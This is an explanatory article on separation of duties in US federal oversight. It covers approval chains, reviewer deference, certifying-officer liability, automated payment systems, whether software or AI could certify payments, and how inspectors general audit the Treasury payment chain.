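# Separation of duties in human oversight of automated and AI-initiated actions

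## What separation of duties is and why approvals are given in sequence

Separation of duties is the practice of dividing an action among several people so that none of them can start it, approve it, carry it out and check it alone. Auditors also call it "segregation of duties". Companies and governments use it mostly to protect money, and governments also use it for grants, penalties and access to computer systems. The practice is older than computers, but agencies must now adapt it to actions that computer programs or AI systems prepare, propose or carry out.

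Suppose a government field office wants to buy twenty laptops at $1,500 each. Someone has to authorize the $30,000 expense. Someone receives the laptops and keeps them in a locked room. Someone records the order, delivery and payment in the accounts, and someone later checks the accounts against the invoice and the laptops actually on the shelf. These four duties are authorizing, holding the asset, recording and checking. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, gives much the same list in its *Standards for Internal Control in the Federal Government* (2025), known as the Green Book.

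Theft and mistakes can go unnoticed when one person holds two of these duties. An official who authorizes purchases and also holds the goods can order two more laptops than the office needs and take them home. A storekeeper who also keeps the accounts can take a laptop and write it off as broken. Even an honest bookkeeper may miss mistakes when she checks her own entries.

When duties are separated, someone who wants to steal needs an accomplice. The Missouri Office of Administration's *Separation of Duties*, a guideline for that state's agencies, assumes that two or more people are much less likely to collude than one person is to misbehave alone. That is plausible, but GAO acknowledges that separation can reduce, but not eliminate, the risk that a manager overrides the controls, because employees can act together.

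In a government agency, the chain usually begins with a proposal, before any of the four duties. The program officer knows the subject, such as which laptops field staff need or the merits of a grant application. Program officers may examine a case, ask for more papers and recommend an answer, but they may not commit the agency. That power belongs to the authorizing official, who may approve, refuse or send back the case, and who answers for the result. The duties are no longer separate if the authorizing official writes the recommendation and then approves it.

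The title "authorizing official" causes some confusion. In grant-making, it can mean the person whose signature binds the agency to an award or its cancellation. In computer security, it means the senior official who accepts the risk of running a system and who may never see any of its transactions.

The inspector general works inside the agency but outside the chain, and statute protects the office's independence. Inspectors general may audit and investigate what the other officials did, but they may not run a program or approve its spending. GAO does not count their work as part of an agency's own controls, so management still has to arrange the fourth duty, checking. If an agency relies on its inspector general to compare invoices with deliveries, nobody will compare them for most purchases.

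### The federal rules

Federal executive agencies have to follow the Green Book, GAO's standards for internal control. The Federal Managers' Financial Integrity Act of 1982 requires the head of GAO, the Comptroller General, to issue the standards and requires the agencies to set up controls that meet them. The current edition replaced the 2014 edition and took effect with fiscal year 2026. It has seventeen principles, and separation of duties comes under Principle 10, which covers designing controls that bring risks down to an acceptable level.

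Under GAO's standards, managers need only "consider" assigning incompatible duties to different people when they design controls. Where separation is not practical, they design another control to cover the risk. For riskier transactions, they may require approval from several levels or units, which GAO calls multilevel authorization. The standards divide up duties and leave each agency to decide which post holds which one.

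In Principle 11, which covers information technology, GAO suggests separating the people who design a new system from those who test it and those who put it into service, and separating the people who process transactions from those who manage the database. This matters in the laptop case because somebody who can rewrite the purchasing software could remove the approval step instead of forging an approval. GAO adds in a footnote that where an agency relies on AI to inform, influence or execute decisions, managers design controls over the data sources and the processing that follows. The footnote does not specify which of the four duties an AI system may perform.

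The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency, gives more detailed rules for computer systems in *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), a catalogue of safeguards usually cited as SP 800-53. Under AC-5, its control on separation of duties, an organization writes down which duties need different people and then sets each person's access rights to match. The second step matters because the computer system then enforces the rule. For example, a clerk who may enter invoices has no button for approving them.

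NIST also warns that staff who administer access rights should not administer the audit functions, since they could otherwise grant themselves a right, use it and delete the record. It adds that a violation can span several systems. For example, a clerk might have rights in the purchasing system and the payment system that are harmless separately but together let her pay a supplier she has invented.

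Dual authorization, numbered AC-3(2), is a narrower and stricter control. The organization picks certain commands, and the system executes them only after two authorized people approve. NIST advises organizations to consider rotating the people who share this duty to make collusion harder. It also advises them to consider the risk of requiring two approvals when public safety depends on an immediate response. A minor update in August 2025 changed neither control.

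NIST's AC-5 concerns the duties of "individuals". The next control in the catalogue, on least privilege (giving each account only the access its task needs), covers both users and "processes acting on behalf of users". The limits on access therefore apply to a program that works for a clerk, but nothing in AC-5 suggests that two programs count as two people. On a plain reading, a clerk who runs one program to enter invoices and another to approve them still holds both duties.

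GAO accepts that small organizations struggle to separate duties and offers substitutes, such as an extra level of review for the most important processes, inspection of randomly chosen transactions and their supporting papers, periodic counts of the assets, and checks on the supervisor's reconciliations. For an agency where one person performs every role, the Missouri Office of Administration asks for compensating controls such as closer personnel security and more auditing. In the laptop case, one clerk might still do everything, while a manager from another office checks five randomly chosen orders each quarter and counts the laptops. Most of these substitutes deter theft and limit how long it can go on, but they detect a loss only after it has happened.

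### Why officials act one after another

None of these rules sets an order for approvals. Two officials could review the laptop request separately at the same time and then compare answers. Governments mostly use sequential approval instead, in which each official acts after the previous one and can see what that person decided.

One reason for the sequence is that the officials answer different questions. The program officer asks whether the field staff need laptops and whether these are the right ones. The authorizing official asks whether the agency has the money and the legal power to buy them, and whether something else should take priority. There is little point in settling the second set of questions before the first. The order also saves senior officials time. If the program officer finds thirty usable laptops in storage, the request ends there and nobody further up has to read it.

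Officials who pass a request forward include the quotes, the program officer's reasons, and any objection with the reply to it. Each official adds to this record, creating an audit trail, an account made at the time of who did what and on what evidence. GAO expects agencies to keep such documentation readily available for examination. Finally, one identifiable person gives the last approval. If the laptops turn out to be useless, the agency knows who approved them, which is harder to establish after a committee vote.

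All of this happens before the money leaves. GAO tells managers to prioritize preventive controls over what it calls the "pay and chase model", in which an agency pays first and tries to recover mistaken payments later. Recovery costs more than prevention, and sometimes the money can't be recovered.

Separation of duties causes delay. GAO counts time as a cost of controls but does not accept cost alone as a reason to omit them. GAO's *Strengthening Accountability in the Federal Government* (2025) gives the example of the pandemic, when agencies paid out money quickly to meet an emergency and it became clear how hard it was to prevent fraud and payment errors. This is decent evidence that speed makes fraud and errors harder to prevent, but it is much weaker evidence on whether another signature on every unemployment claim would have been worth the wait for people who were out of work.

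Approving in sequence can also weaken each reviewer's sense of responsibility, even though one named official makes the final decision. A program officer may recommend a purchase more freely knowing that somebody else decides, and the authorizing official may sign more freely knowing that an expert has already looked at it. A purchase that nobody examined properly can then end up with two signatures. The authorizing official's reliance is called deference, which means adopting an earlier reviewer's conclusion instead of judging the evidence afresh.

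### What a second reviewer adds

A small calculation shows how much deference costs. Suppose that each of two reviewers, judging for themselves, misses 10% of bad actions. A bad purchase therefore gets past the first reviewer with probability 0.1. The second reviewer then adopts that approval with probability *d*. Otherwise, with probability 1 − *d*, the second reviewer judges afresh and misses the problem one time in ten. The chance that both miss it is

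0.1 × (*d* + (1 − *d*) × 0.1)

which simplifies to 0.01 + 0.09*d*. With no deference, 1% of bad purchases get through. If the second reviewer defers four times in five, 8.2% do. With complete deference the figure is 10%, exactly what one reviewer would have achieved alone, and the agency is paying for a signature.

Reviewers also refuse purchases they should approve. If each of two reviewers independently turns down 5% of good purchases, a good purchase is approved by both with probability 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.9025, so the pair refuses 9.75%. Deference lowers this figure too, because a second reviewer who adopts the first one's approval adds no refusals.

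| Chance that the second reviewer defers | Bad actions that pass both | Good actions refused |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 9.75% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 7.4% |
| 0.8 | 8.2% | 5.95% |
| 1 | 10% | 5% |

Whether a second reviewer is worth having depends on how common bad proposals are and how much harm they do. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 proposals are bad, and one reviewer lets 5 of them through while two independent reviewers let through 0.5 on average. The second reviewer then stops 4.5 more bad proposals but also turns down about 45 more good ones. This is worthwhile only if a bad action does more than ten times the harm of refusing a good one. A bad laptop order may well not do that much harm, especially if the office can't easily resubmit a refused order, but a bad action that nobody can reverse easily could.

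The 1% figure is also a best case, because it assumes that the two reviewers make unrelated mistakes. A forged quote that fools the program officer will probably fool the next person who reads it. If the second reviewer never defers but misses half of what the first one missed, 5% of bad purchases get through. That is about the same as with a reviewer who defers 44% of the time, so an auditor who counted only the bad purchases that got through could not tell whether the second reviewer was deferring.

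The economists Sah and Stiglitz studied this trade-off in general form in *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (1986). They assumed that people sometimes accept bad projects and sometimes reject good ones, and examined how the arrangement of decision-makers changes the total number of errors. They compared a hierarchy, where a project needs approval at each level, with a "polyarchy", where any one of several decision-makers can take it up. Two reviewers in series form a hierarchy. If the same two reviewers were in a polyarchy, where either could approve alone, they would refuse only 0.25% of good purchases but let through 19% of bad ones. Each arrangement reduces one kind of error and increases the other, without making the individual reviewers any more accurate.

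Longer chains approve fewer bad purchases but refuse more good ones. Three independent reviewers would let through only 0.1% of bad purchases and refuse about 14% of good ones. *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) therefore treats the size of the organization as something to optimize, and weighs the gain from more evaluation against its cost.

Sah and Stiglitz also warn in the 1986 article that an organization's structure affects both how individual errors combine and which errors individuals make. The 10% miss rate in the calculation above may therefore rise once the program officer knows that somebody else will check their work.

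### When following the first reviewer is reasonable

Deference is sometimes laziness, but a careful official can also have good reason to defer, which makes the problem harder to remove. The theory of information cascades explains why. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) reviews thirty years of work on people who decide in turn and can see what their predecessors chose. A person is in an information cascade when the best choice no longer depends on that person's own evidence.

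In their simplest example, Ann, Bob and Carol choose in turn whether to adopt something. Each has one private piece of evidence, equally reliable and right more often than not, and sees the earlier choices but not the evidence behind them. Ann follows her own evidence, so if she adopts, Bob can infer that hers was favorable. If his is unfavorable, the two cancel out, and by assumption he follows his own. If Ann and Bob both adopt, Carol can infer that both had favorable evidence, which outweighs hers even if it is unfavorable, so she adopts. Her choice therefore reveals nothing about her own evidence, and everyone after her faces the same decision and makes the same choice. On average, fewer than four people use their own evidence before a cascade starts, and the choice they settle on may be wrong.

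In this example the third person is the first to set private evidence aside. In a chain of two equally well-informed officials, the second should therefore have no rational reason to defer to the first, while in a chain of five the later signatures stop adding information. But program officers and authorizing officials are not usually equally well informed. Suppose that good and bad purchases are equally common, that the program officer's judgment is right 90% of the time and that the authorizing official's is right 70% of the time. The program officer approves a purchase and the authorizing official has doubts. The odds that the purchase is good are 9 to 1 based on the program officer's judgment alone and 3 to 7 based on the authorizing official's alone. Multiplying them gives odds of about 4 to 1 in favor. An authorizing official who signs despite the doubts is reasoning correctly, but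 the record will not show those doubts.

Bikhchandani and colleagues note that groups pool information especially badly when the best-informed people decide first. Letting junior people go first therefore helps if senior people are better informed, although the researchers cite one model in which people also worry about their reputations and this order can do badly. Government approval chains put the junior official first, but that official is often the expert on the merits of a purchase or grant.

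Asking a different question at each stage offers some protection against officials deferring to earlier approvers. Carol defers to Ann and Bob because they had evidence on the point she was deciding. An official who has to decide whether a purchase is lawful cannot get the answer from a colleague who studied battery life. This protection is lost once the later official starts asking whether the purchase is a good one, because the program officer has already answered that question.

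What the first official passes on also matters. In the model, cascades arise when people see only their predecessors' choices. When they can also see the evidence behind those choices, information keeps accumulating and later decisions become almost certain to be right. If a program officer sends up the quotes, the reasons and the weak points, the authorizing official can judge the case itself, provided they read the file. If the form has only a ticked box marked "recommended", the official can do little except agree or disagree with a colleague.

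A more drastic remedy is to keep the reviewers apart. Bikhchandani and colleagues describe a model by Khanna and Slezak in which employees investigate a project and make recommendations. When they announce their recommendations one after another, they put less effort into investigating, because they expect to learn from the others, and they tend to follow whoever spoke earlier. Both problems shrink when each employee reports separately to a manager, provided the firm can cheaply keep the employees from talking to one another. This is close to blind review, in which the second reviewer does not know the first one's conclusion. Forensic scientists have run experiments comparing blind review with informed review, in which the second reviewer does know it. An agency could have two program officers assess the same grant application blind, but it could not easily do the same with the authorizing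 official, who has to sign the program officer's recommendation.

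## Federal payments: the preparer, the certifying officer and the disbursing officer

Suppose the twenty laptops have arrived and the supplier has sent a bill for $30,000. In most civilian agencies, the office that bought them cannot pay the bill itself. One person in the agency prepares the payment. Another, the certifying officer, vouches that the payment is legal, proper and correct, and may have to repay it personally if it is not. A disbursing officer at the Treasury then sends the money, and may do so only on a certified request.

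Most federal money passes through this chain. In fiscal year 2025, the Bureau of the Fiscal Service, the Treasury's payment office, made nearly 1.3 billion payments worth over $6 trillion for more than 250 federal entities. These were more than 88% of all federal payments, according to the Treasury Office of Inspector General's audit *Fiscal Service's Sensitive Payment Systems' Controls are Generally Adequate but Weaknesses and Deficiencies Exist* (2026).

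### From invoice to payment

A data entry operator in the agency starts the payment by creating a payment schedule in the Treasury's Secure Payment System. A schedule is a group of one or more payments of the same type that the Treasury has to release together. The laptop schedule might hold a single payment, with the supplier's name and taxpayer number, the amount and the date.

A certifying officer in the same agency then examines the schedule and certifies it. The operator and the certifying officer have separate roles in the system, which the Treasury Financial Manual's *Payment Issue Resolution* describes as "a strictly enforced separation of duties". The certifying officer signs with an electronic credential held on a physical device. Since November 2018 the bureau has required officers to complete its *Certifying Officer Training* whenever it issues or renews their credentials.

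The Bureau of the Fiscal Service's training sheet *Legal, Proper, and Correct* explains what the officer vouches for. A payment is legal if the law permits it. It is proper if Congress has appropriated the funds, the documents are in order, and someone has received, inspected and accepted the goods. It is correct if the name, address and amount are right and the agency has not already paid. For the laptops, the officer would want to see the invoice and a signed record of delivery.

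The Secure Payment System authenticates the certification and passes the schedule to another Treasury system, which validates it and issues the payment, for example by bank transfer or check. Before the money goes out, disbursing officials compare the supplier's name and taxpayer number with a list of people and firms with overdue debts to federal or state agencies. If they find a match, the Treasury withholds some or all of the payment, as far as the law allows.

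Agencies with many payments to make send the Treasury a bulk file instead, and the certifying officer certifies a summary schedule. The officer can check the number of payments and the total but, unlike the officer who certifies the laptop payment, cannot realistically read every invoice.

### What each officer answers for

Congress and the president separated these duties in stages. GAO's *Principles of Federal Appropriations Law* (2006) notes that in many agencies the same person once prepared, examined and paid a voucher, the document that requests a payment. In 1912 Congress barred disbursing officers from preparing and auditing their own vouchers. A 1933 executive order moved most civilian disbursing into the Treasury and made the officials who certified payments answerable for them. Confusion followed over who was liable for what, and GAO asked Congress for "the closest possible relationship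 between liability and fault". Congress settled the division in a December 1941 law, now codified as two sections of title 31 of the U.S. Code.

Under the U.S. Code's *31 USC 3325*, the disbursing officer may pay only on a voucher certified by the head of the agency or by "an officer or employee" whom the head has authorized in writing. The disbursing officer also examines the voucher, where necessary, to decide whether it is in proper form, certified and approved, and correctly computed from the certified facts, but is not responsible for checking whether the laptops arrived.

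Under section 3528, *Responsibilities and relief from liability of certifying officials*, the certifying officer is responsible for the information in the voucher and its supporting records, for the arithmetic, and for the legality of the payment. The officer has to repay the money if the payment was wrong because of an inaccurate or misleading certificate, if the law prohibited it, or if it did not represent a legal obligation under the appropriation.

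This liability is strict, so it arises as soon as the wrong payment goes out, whether or not the officer was careless. GAO adds that an order from a superior is no excuse and that advice from the agency's lawyers does not guarantee protection. The government often tries to recover the money from the payee first, but does not have to. An officer who has doubts can ask the head of GAO, the Comptroller General, for a decision before certifying, and that decision protects the officer. This lets a junior official escalate a question outside the agency. Doing so may take some courage, and in 1989 the director of the Indian Health Service reminded managers, in *Certifying Officers Roles and Responsibilities*, to let these officers work "free from fear of reprisals".

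The Comptroller General may also relieve an officer of liability for a wrong payment if the officer relied on official records and could not have discovered the truth by reasonable diligence and inquiry, or if the agency took on the obligation in good faith, no law specifically prohibited the payment, and the government received value for it. The Comptroller General may still refuse relief if the agency did not try hard enough to collect from the payee. In 2006, GAO knew of no officer who had met either test and been denied relief, so in practice the strict rule is much closer to a rule against carelessness.

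### Four purchases worth $402.81

Jeffrey Elmore certified the purchase card bills of a Defense Logistics Agency center at an air base in Ohio. Auditors found four improper payments, and the center asked GAO to relieve him of liability for them. In decision B-307693, *Mr. Jeffrey Elmore--Request for Relief of Financial Liability* (2007), GAO denied relief for all four because he knew or should have known that something was wrong.

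| Payment | Amount | Why GAO found no good faith |
|---|---|---|
| Two restaurant lunches for contractors and staff | $360.00 | Local rules already prohibited buying food with the card |
| Disposable coffee cups for visitors | $22.81 | An earlier audit had found the same kind of purchase improper |
| Late fee for a university course | $20.00 | He had no document explaining the fee and did not ask about it |

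The center said a lawyer had approved the lunches orally. The lawyers denied this and pointed to an earlier opinion in which they had advised the opposite. Elmore also claimed oral approval for the cups, and again nobody could produce a record.

The late fee shows how an error can get past several people. The employee who incurred it retired and left her successor a note that a fee might appear. The successor approved the charge based on the note, and Elmore certified it based on the successor's approval. The university later found that it should not have charged the fee, but refused to return the money.

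Under the agency's own rules, certifying officials were not to dispute improper charges if the bank that issued the card was entitled to payment. Read literally, the rules would have made Elmore liable for charges he was not allowed to question. GAO rejected that reading because an officer who is responsible for the legality of a payment must be able to refuse it.

In a much larger case from 1977, which GAO describes in its manual, a Department of Transportation employee stole more than $850,000 by adding his own name to six vouchers for mass transit grants. Each voucher listed about ten payees. If he added his name before certification, the certifying officer should have noticed one man with a suburban address among the transit agencies. If he added it afterwards, the total on the voucher could not have matched the payments listed when the officer certified it. GAO considered the officer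 negligent either way and told the department to collect from the officer whatever it could not recover from the thief.

### Whether a machine could certify

A computer program is neither "an officer or employee" nor the head of an agency. On a plain reading of section 3325, a program therefore cannot certify a voucher, and a disbursing officer cannot lawfully pay a voucher that only a program has approved. The word "official" in the liability section may seem broader, but according to the U.S. Code's notes, the 1982 revision substituted it for "officer or employee" to make the wording consistent. The duty to repay and the tests of diligence and good faith also make little sense for software, which has no money of its own.

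Software can still do much of the work. GAO agreed in 1978 that automated systems could in principle examine claims before payment in child nutrition programs. In 1990 it allowed a private bank to print and deliver checks for the Bureau of Indian Affairs if a federal disbursing officer kept managerial and judgmental responsibility. By the same reasoning, an AI system could probably prepare the laptop schedule, compare it with the invoice and recommend certification.

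A program could not properly take over the signature. In 1984, GAO accepted that a certifying officer could sign with an electronic symbol, provided that the symbol was unique, the disbursing officer could verify it, and it stayed in the certifying officer's sole control or custody. An officer who handed the symbol to a program and let it certify payments overnight would not meet the last condition.

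However, the statute does not specify how carefully the officer must check before signing. In GAO's view, that depends on the circumstances. An officer who approves whatever the software recommends meets the statute's requirement for an "officer or employee" but adds no judgment, and by the 1970s many officers were already doing something close to this.

### When officers could no longer check each payment

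GAO's *Improvements Needed in Managing Automated Decisionmaking by Computers Throughout the Federal Government* (1976) reported that federal computers were causing more than 1.7 billion payments and other actions a year without anyone reviewing whether they were correct. The unreviewed payments alone came to at least $26 billion. GAO's *New Methods Needed for Checking Payments Made by Computers* (1977) found that the people who were supposed to vouch for such payments often could not examine the documents that showed whether a payment was proper.

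The Joint Financial Management Improvement Program (JFMIP), which GAO ran with the Treasury and two other agencies, followed this up in June 1980 with a study, *Assuring Accurate and Legal Payments*. It covered 36 payment systems in 16 departments and agencies, which together paid out $200 billion a year. The researchers examined how each system worked and asked certifying officers what they actually did.

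One system produced 1.2 million payments a month, worth $350 million. The certifying officer was a records examiner at grade GS-4, near the bottom of the federal pay scale. The officer compared the totals on a detailed list with those on a summary and certified the summary if they agreed. To check every payment in 20 working days of eight hours each, the officer would have had about half a second per payment. The officer did not know that certifying the payments meant vouching for their legality and being personally liable for any that were wrong.

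Other officers were in a similar position. One spent at most fifteen minutes a day on certification. A payroll supervisor certified the pay of more than 200,000 employees, whose time sheets were kept at more than 200 other locations. JFMIP asked officials at 13 departments and agencies whether certifying and disbursing officers had adequate assurance about the systems they relied on, and seven said they did not. One very large system had no documentation, and nobody in the organization could explain it in detail.

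Comparing totals can reveal that records have gone missing between two computers, but not whether a pensioner is still entitled to a pension. On entitlement, these officers deferred completely to the system and to the field staff who supplied its data, and most had no power to question the result. JFMIP concluded that certification was frequently "just a rubber-stamp process".

### Checking the system instead

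JFMIP wanted certifying officers to rely on the payment system instead of having clerks reread every invoice, provided that other people had checked the system and would take responsibility for it. An agency would first have to define the system as everything from the review of the original documents to the release of the money. Many agencies were counting only the computer, even though a computer will pay a false invoice that someone has entered correctly.

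The head of the agency would then appoint a system assurance officer for each payment system, normally the controller or someone with similar skills. Managers responsible for the system's main parts, such as program design, data entry and processing, would become "key officials". Each would review their part at least once a year, and also whenever the system changed significantly or a key official left. They would then either confirm that the part was working or report what was wrong. The system assurance officer would use these confirmations to tell the certifying officers whether they could rely on the system.

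If the certifying officers did not receive that assurance, they were to stop certifying payments. Pensioners and employees would still need their money, so the system assurance officer would certify payments until the system was fixed and make sure the agency recovered any mistaken ones. This was the best part of the plan because it shifted the decision whether to make payments using a faulty system from a clerk who could do nothing about the fault to someone with direct access to the head of the agency.

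The confirmations were a weaker safeguard because managers would be reporting on their own work, and the system assurance officer would not normally have staff to verify their reports. JFMIP therefore also called for independent audits of each whole system by people who had not designed it and did not run it. Inspectors general or internal auditors would also examine the assurance plan. At the time, about half the agencies in the study left their internal auditors out of periodic system reviews.

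JFMIP also recommended error tolerances. At 1.2 million payments a month, an error rate of one in 10,000 means 120 wrong payments, and preventing the last few may cost more than it saves. Agencies would agree with GAO on an acceptable rate for each system. They would still have to try to recover the money, and the tolerance would cover only honest mistakes.

### What the government adopted

GAO had already changed its test for relief in the 1977 report, announcing that it would consider whether an officer had evidence, at the time of payment, that the automated system could produce accurate and legal payments. By 2006, GAO described the basic question, where nobody could verify individual payments, as whether the officer had reasonably relied on the system. Officers' liability did not change. According to GAO's *Payment Processing* (2005), officers must also know enough about the automated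 systems to do their job.

GAO's decision B-291001, *Transportation Security Administration's Proposed Time and…* (2002), concerned the new agency's plan to have airport screeners swipe cards at the start and end of their shifts. Four certifying officers worried about the resulting payroll data, partly because a senior official at each airport would approve up to 1,000 time records for people he or she did not supervise. GAO answered that the real approval came earlier, from first-line supervisors who had seen the screeners at work, and that the senior official did not need firsthand knowledge because he or she only verified that the data had arrived unchanged and passed the automated checks.

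GAO also told the agency to test the system and give its certifying officers documents showing that it worked, which would support a later request for relief. This is close to what JFMIP wanted, except that GAO does not insist on a system assurance officer to supply the evidence. Other parts of JFMIP's plan exist separately. The Federal Managers' Financial Integrity Act, passed two years after the study, made agencies review their internal controls every year and report serious weaknesses. The Bureau of the Fiscal Service's *Delegated Disbursing Agency Self Certification Guide* (2024) requires agencies that disburse money under power delegated by the Treasury to certify their own compliance with that act. The compulsory training for certifying officers resembles another JFMIP recommendation, though it came 38 years later.

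The rules are more cautious about error tolerances. Since 1964 the law has let agencies examine a random sample of smaller vouchers before payment, instead of all of them. The limit was $2,500 per voucher when GAO described the rule in 2006. An officer who follows an authorized sampling plan in good faith is not liable for errors in vouchers outside the sample. In 1987 GAO also let the Department of Veterans Affairs pay claims of up to $35 for training supplies without receipts, if past audits had found few false claims and the department could detect repeated ones. These arrangements allow for some undetected errors, but no agency may knowingly overpay.

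### Separation inside software

When software carries out most of the steps, it can be hard to tell which steps need different people. The Coast Guard asked GAO about this at its finance center, where many certifying officers together certified hundreds of invoices a day. Staff in another division then generated a file of the payments due on a given date and sent it to the Treasury. Within an hour, the Treasury reported the number and total value of the payments it had received. A technician entered the payments in the Treasury's certification system, and a certifying officer checked that the count and total matched before approving the transmission.

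Sometimes this last officer had also certified some of the invoices in the file. GAO's decision *Coast Guard--Electronic Certification Procedures* (B-302789, 2005) found that signing at both stages did not breach separation of duties, because the officer could not change the file or open the invoices at the final stage and so had no opportunity to misuse the second role. An officer who certified an invoice was liable for the payment, but one who confirmed the totals was liable only for mistakes in processing the schedule.

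GAO based its decision on what each person was able to do rather than on the number of signatures. That seems the right test for software, but the result depends on access rights, which can change. GAO relied on the Coast Guard's written assurance that the officer could not alter the file. If a later update had let the same officer edit payees, GAO's reasoning would no longer have held, even if the written procedure had stayed the same.

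The final check is also narrow. Matching the count and the total would reveal a dropped or added payment but not a change of payee, because redirecting the $30,000 for the laptops to another account changes neither figure. People who can alter the file between certification and transmission therefore need the most watching, and a second signature on the totals does little to control them.

### Whether liability still keeps officers careful

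GAO argues that making a certifying officer repay even part of a loss warns other officers, though it does not expect anyone to come up with several hundred thousand dollars. It concedes that nobody can determine how large the deterrent effect is. JFMIP found some support for GAO's argument. Certifying officers in mostly manual systems knew more about their responsibilities, and the threat of liability provided "a degree of control". But these officers had also received more training and could see the documents, so the threat may not be why they were careful.

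Liability also gives officers a reason to question payments and gives others a reason to take those questions seriously. The four officers challenged the airport payroll system while the agency was still introducing it, and GAO recommended extra controls as a result. In a 2004 case, certifying officers twice questioned a payment for food at a staff program. GAO said it considers certifying officers' views carefully because they, unlike other officials, have to repay improper payments they certify.

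The objection to holding officers liable is that they cannot answer for what they cannot inspect. A payroll supervisor cannot check time sheets more carefully when they are stored in 200 other places, and the threat of liability does not affect a clerk who has never heard of it. The officials JFMIP consulted broadly agreed that officers should stay liable, but only to the extent that they could rely on the system and reasonably check the data in front of them. The current test for relieving officers of liability is close to this. It gives them good reason to demand evidence that a system works and to refuse to certify without it, which is useful if they are senior enough to refuse.

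Personal liability also falls most heavily on small payments that a person can read, and much less on automated runs in which one mistake can repeat thousands of times. Elmore lost his case over $402.81 because he could see every charge. An officer who certifies a million payments from a well-tested system would have a good case for relief even if a hidden fault had cost millions.

One answer is to extend liability to the people who control the data and the software, since they are best placed to prevent an automated error. The Department of Defense tried this in 1998 with a regulation that made supervisors who approved time records, officials who received goods and administrators of automated systems repay losses caused by their negligence. GAO's *Department of Defense--Authority to Impose Pecuniary Liability by Regulation* (2000) rejected the regulation because only Congress can create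 such a liability, and GAO knew of no statute that allowed this one. The department could still discipline these employees or mark them down in performance reviews.

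## Inspectors general: how concerns reach them and how one tested the Treasury payment chain

A certifying officer sees one payment schedule at a time. If a colleague has spent months certifying payments she prepared herself, or a software update has stopped the system from keeping the two roles separate, the next officer in the chain may have no way of knowing. Inspectors general look for such faults, but usually after the money has been paid out.

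Most inspectors general work under the Inspector General Act of 1978, which is now part of title 5 of the U.S. Code. The Congressional Research Service counted 74 statutory inspectors general in *Statutory Inspectors General in the Federal Government* (2023). The report's August 2026 update counts 70, with 63 under the Act and seven under separate laws.

### Why an inspector general does not sign payments

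If the Treasury asked its inspector general to approve every payment above $10 million, the office would probably stop a few bad ones. But its auditors would later have to examine payments their own office had approved, and an official accused of wasting money could cite that approval as a defense.

The Act keeps the office out of this position. Under the U.S. Code's *Government Organization and Employees*, inspectors general must audit, investigate, recommend policies against fraud and waste, and keep both the head of the agency and Congress informed of problems. The U.S. Code section on transfers allows the head of the agency to transfer related offices and duties to the inspector general, but not "program operating responsibilities", which would include approving payments.

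The inspector general works under the general supervision of the agency's head or, if the head delegates the task, the next official down. Nobody else in the agency may supervise the office. Generally, neither official may prevent the inspector general from starting or finishing an audit or investigation, or from issuing a subpoena during one.

The Treasury is one of the exceptions. Under the U.S. Code, the Secretary of the Treasury controls audits that need access to certain sensitive information, such as ongoing criminal investigations, intelligence matters, and policy deliberations that could affect markets. The Secretary may stop such an audit to prevent disclosure or significant harm to national interests, but must give written reasons to the inspector general, who sends a copy to Congress within 30 days. The law does not list payment systems, but an audit of payments to a suspected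 fraudster might well need some of the sensitive information it does list.

Inspectors general can recommend corrections but not order them. Australia's Ombudsman, who examined the Robodebt scheme, had the same limitation. An inspector general's office sends the document recommending a correction to the head of the agency and the relevant congressional committees, and posts it online within three days. A statutory note published on GovInfo gives the agency 12 months from the report to complete "final action". If the agency misses the deadline, the inspector general lists the matter in each semiannual report until the agency finishes.

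An agency can lawfully meet that deadline and close a recommendation by rejecting it. Under the U.S. Code definition, a decision to do nothing counts as final action as soon as the agency makes it. The inspector general can then record the disagreement in the semiannual report, and Congress can question the agency or change its budget.

This is a weakness, but an inspector general who could order the Treasury to reprogram its payment system would be making operating decisions, and someone else would have to audit those decisions.

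### How a concern reaches the inspector general

Suppose a certifying officer leaves her electronic credential in the card reader and tells the data entry operator to certify the afternoon's schedules himself. The system records two people, although only one has looked at the payments. The operator knows this, but the supervisor he would report it to may be the officer who told him to do it.

An employee can take a concern to the inspector general, who may receive and investigate employees' complaints under a section of the U.S. Code. The same section bars the office from revealing who complained without that person's consent, unless the inspector general decides that the investigation makes disclosure unavoidable. A separate rule bars the office from identifying a whistleblower to Congress or the public in its reports without consent. In an office with only one operator and one certifying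 officer, either could probably guess that the other had complained.

The Act also bars employees with authority over personnel actions from using that authority, or threatening to use it, to punish someone for complaining to an inspector general. The ban protects people who make an honest mistake, but not those who knew the complaint was false or willfully disregarded whether it was true. Each inspector general appoints a whistleblower protection coordinator, who explains these rights to employees but may not act as their lawyer or advocate.

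A complaint to the inspector general does not stop a payment, and nothing in the Act releases a certifying officer from liability for a wrong payment on the grounds that she reported her doubts.

Inspectors general have a faster route to Congress for the most serious problems. An inspector general who learns of "particularly serious or flagrant problems, abuses, or deficiencies" must immediately report them to the head of the agency, who must pass the report to the appropriate congressional committees within seven calendar days. The agency head may add comments but cannot withhold the report. An inspector general who has reasonable grounds to believe that someone has broken federal criminal law must also report it to the Attorney General.

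Seven days is quick for Congress, but the Bureau of the Fiscal Service makes about 25 million payments in that time at its fiscal year 2025 rate. If the fault is still causing wrong payments, the bureau or the paying agency has to stop them, because neither the inspector general nor a committee of Congress can.

The semiannual reports are slower still, but they must describe any attempt by the agency to interfere with the inspector general's independence, which the other routes can miss. Such interference includes budget limits meant to weaken the office and delays in handing over information. An agency that obstructs an audit therefore risks having to explain itself to Congress, even if the auditors never find out what it was hiding.

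### Testing the chain

The Treasury Office of Inspector General published its audit of the bureau's payment systems on June 8, 2026. The auditors worked from May 2025 to March 2026 and covered three systems: the Secure Payment System, where agencies prepare and certify schedules, and the two systems that issue domestic and international payments. They selected 25 payment controls, including the separation of duties, and had bureau staff demonstrate them in a test environment. The auditors then drew random samples of real payment schedules.

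The auditors sampled 77 of the 56,030 domestic schedules and 81 of the 16,674 international schedules issued in December 2024 and from mid-February to mid-March 2025. For each of the 77, they checked in the system's records whether the data entry operator and the certifying officer were different people and whether certification came before payment. They also checked whether the records in the two systems matched and whether the schedule had passed validation and the other screening that applied to it.

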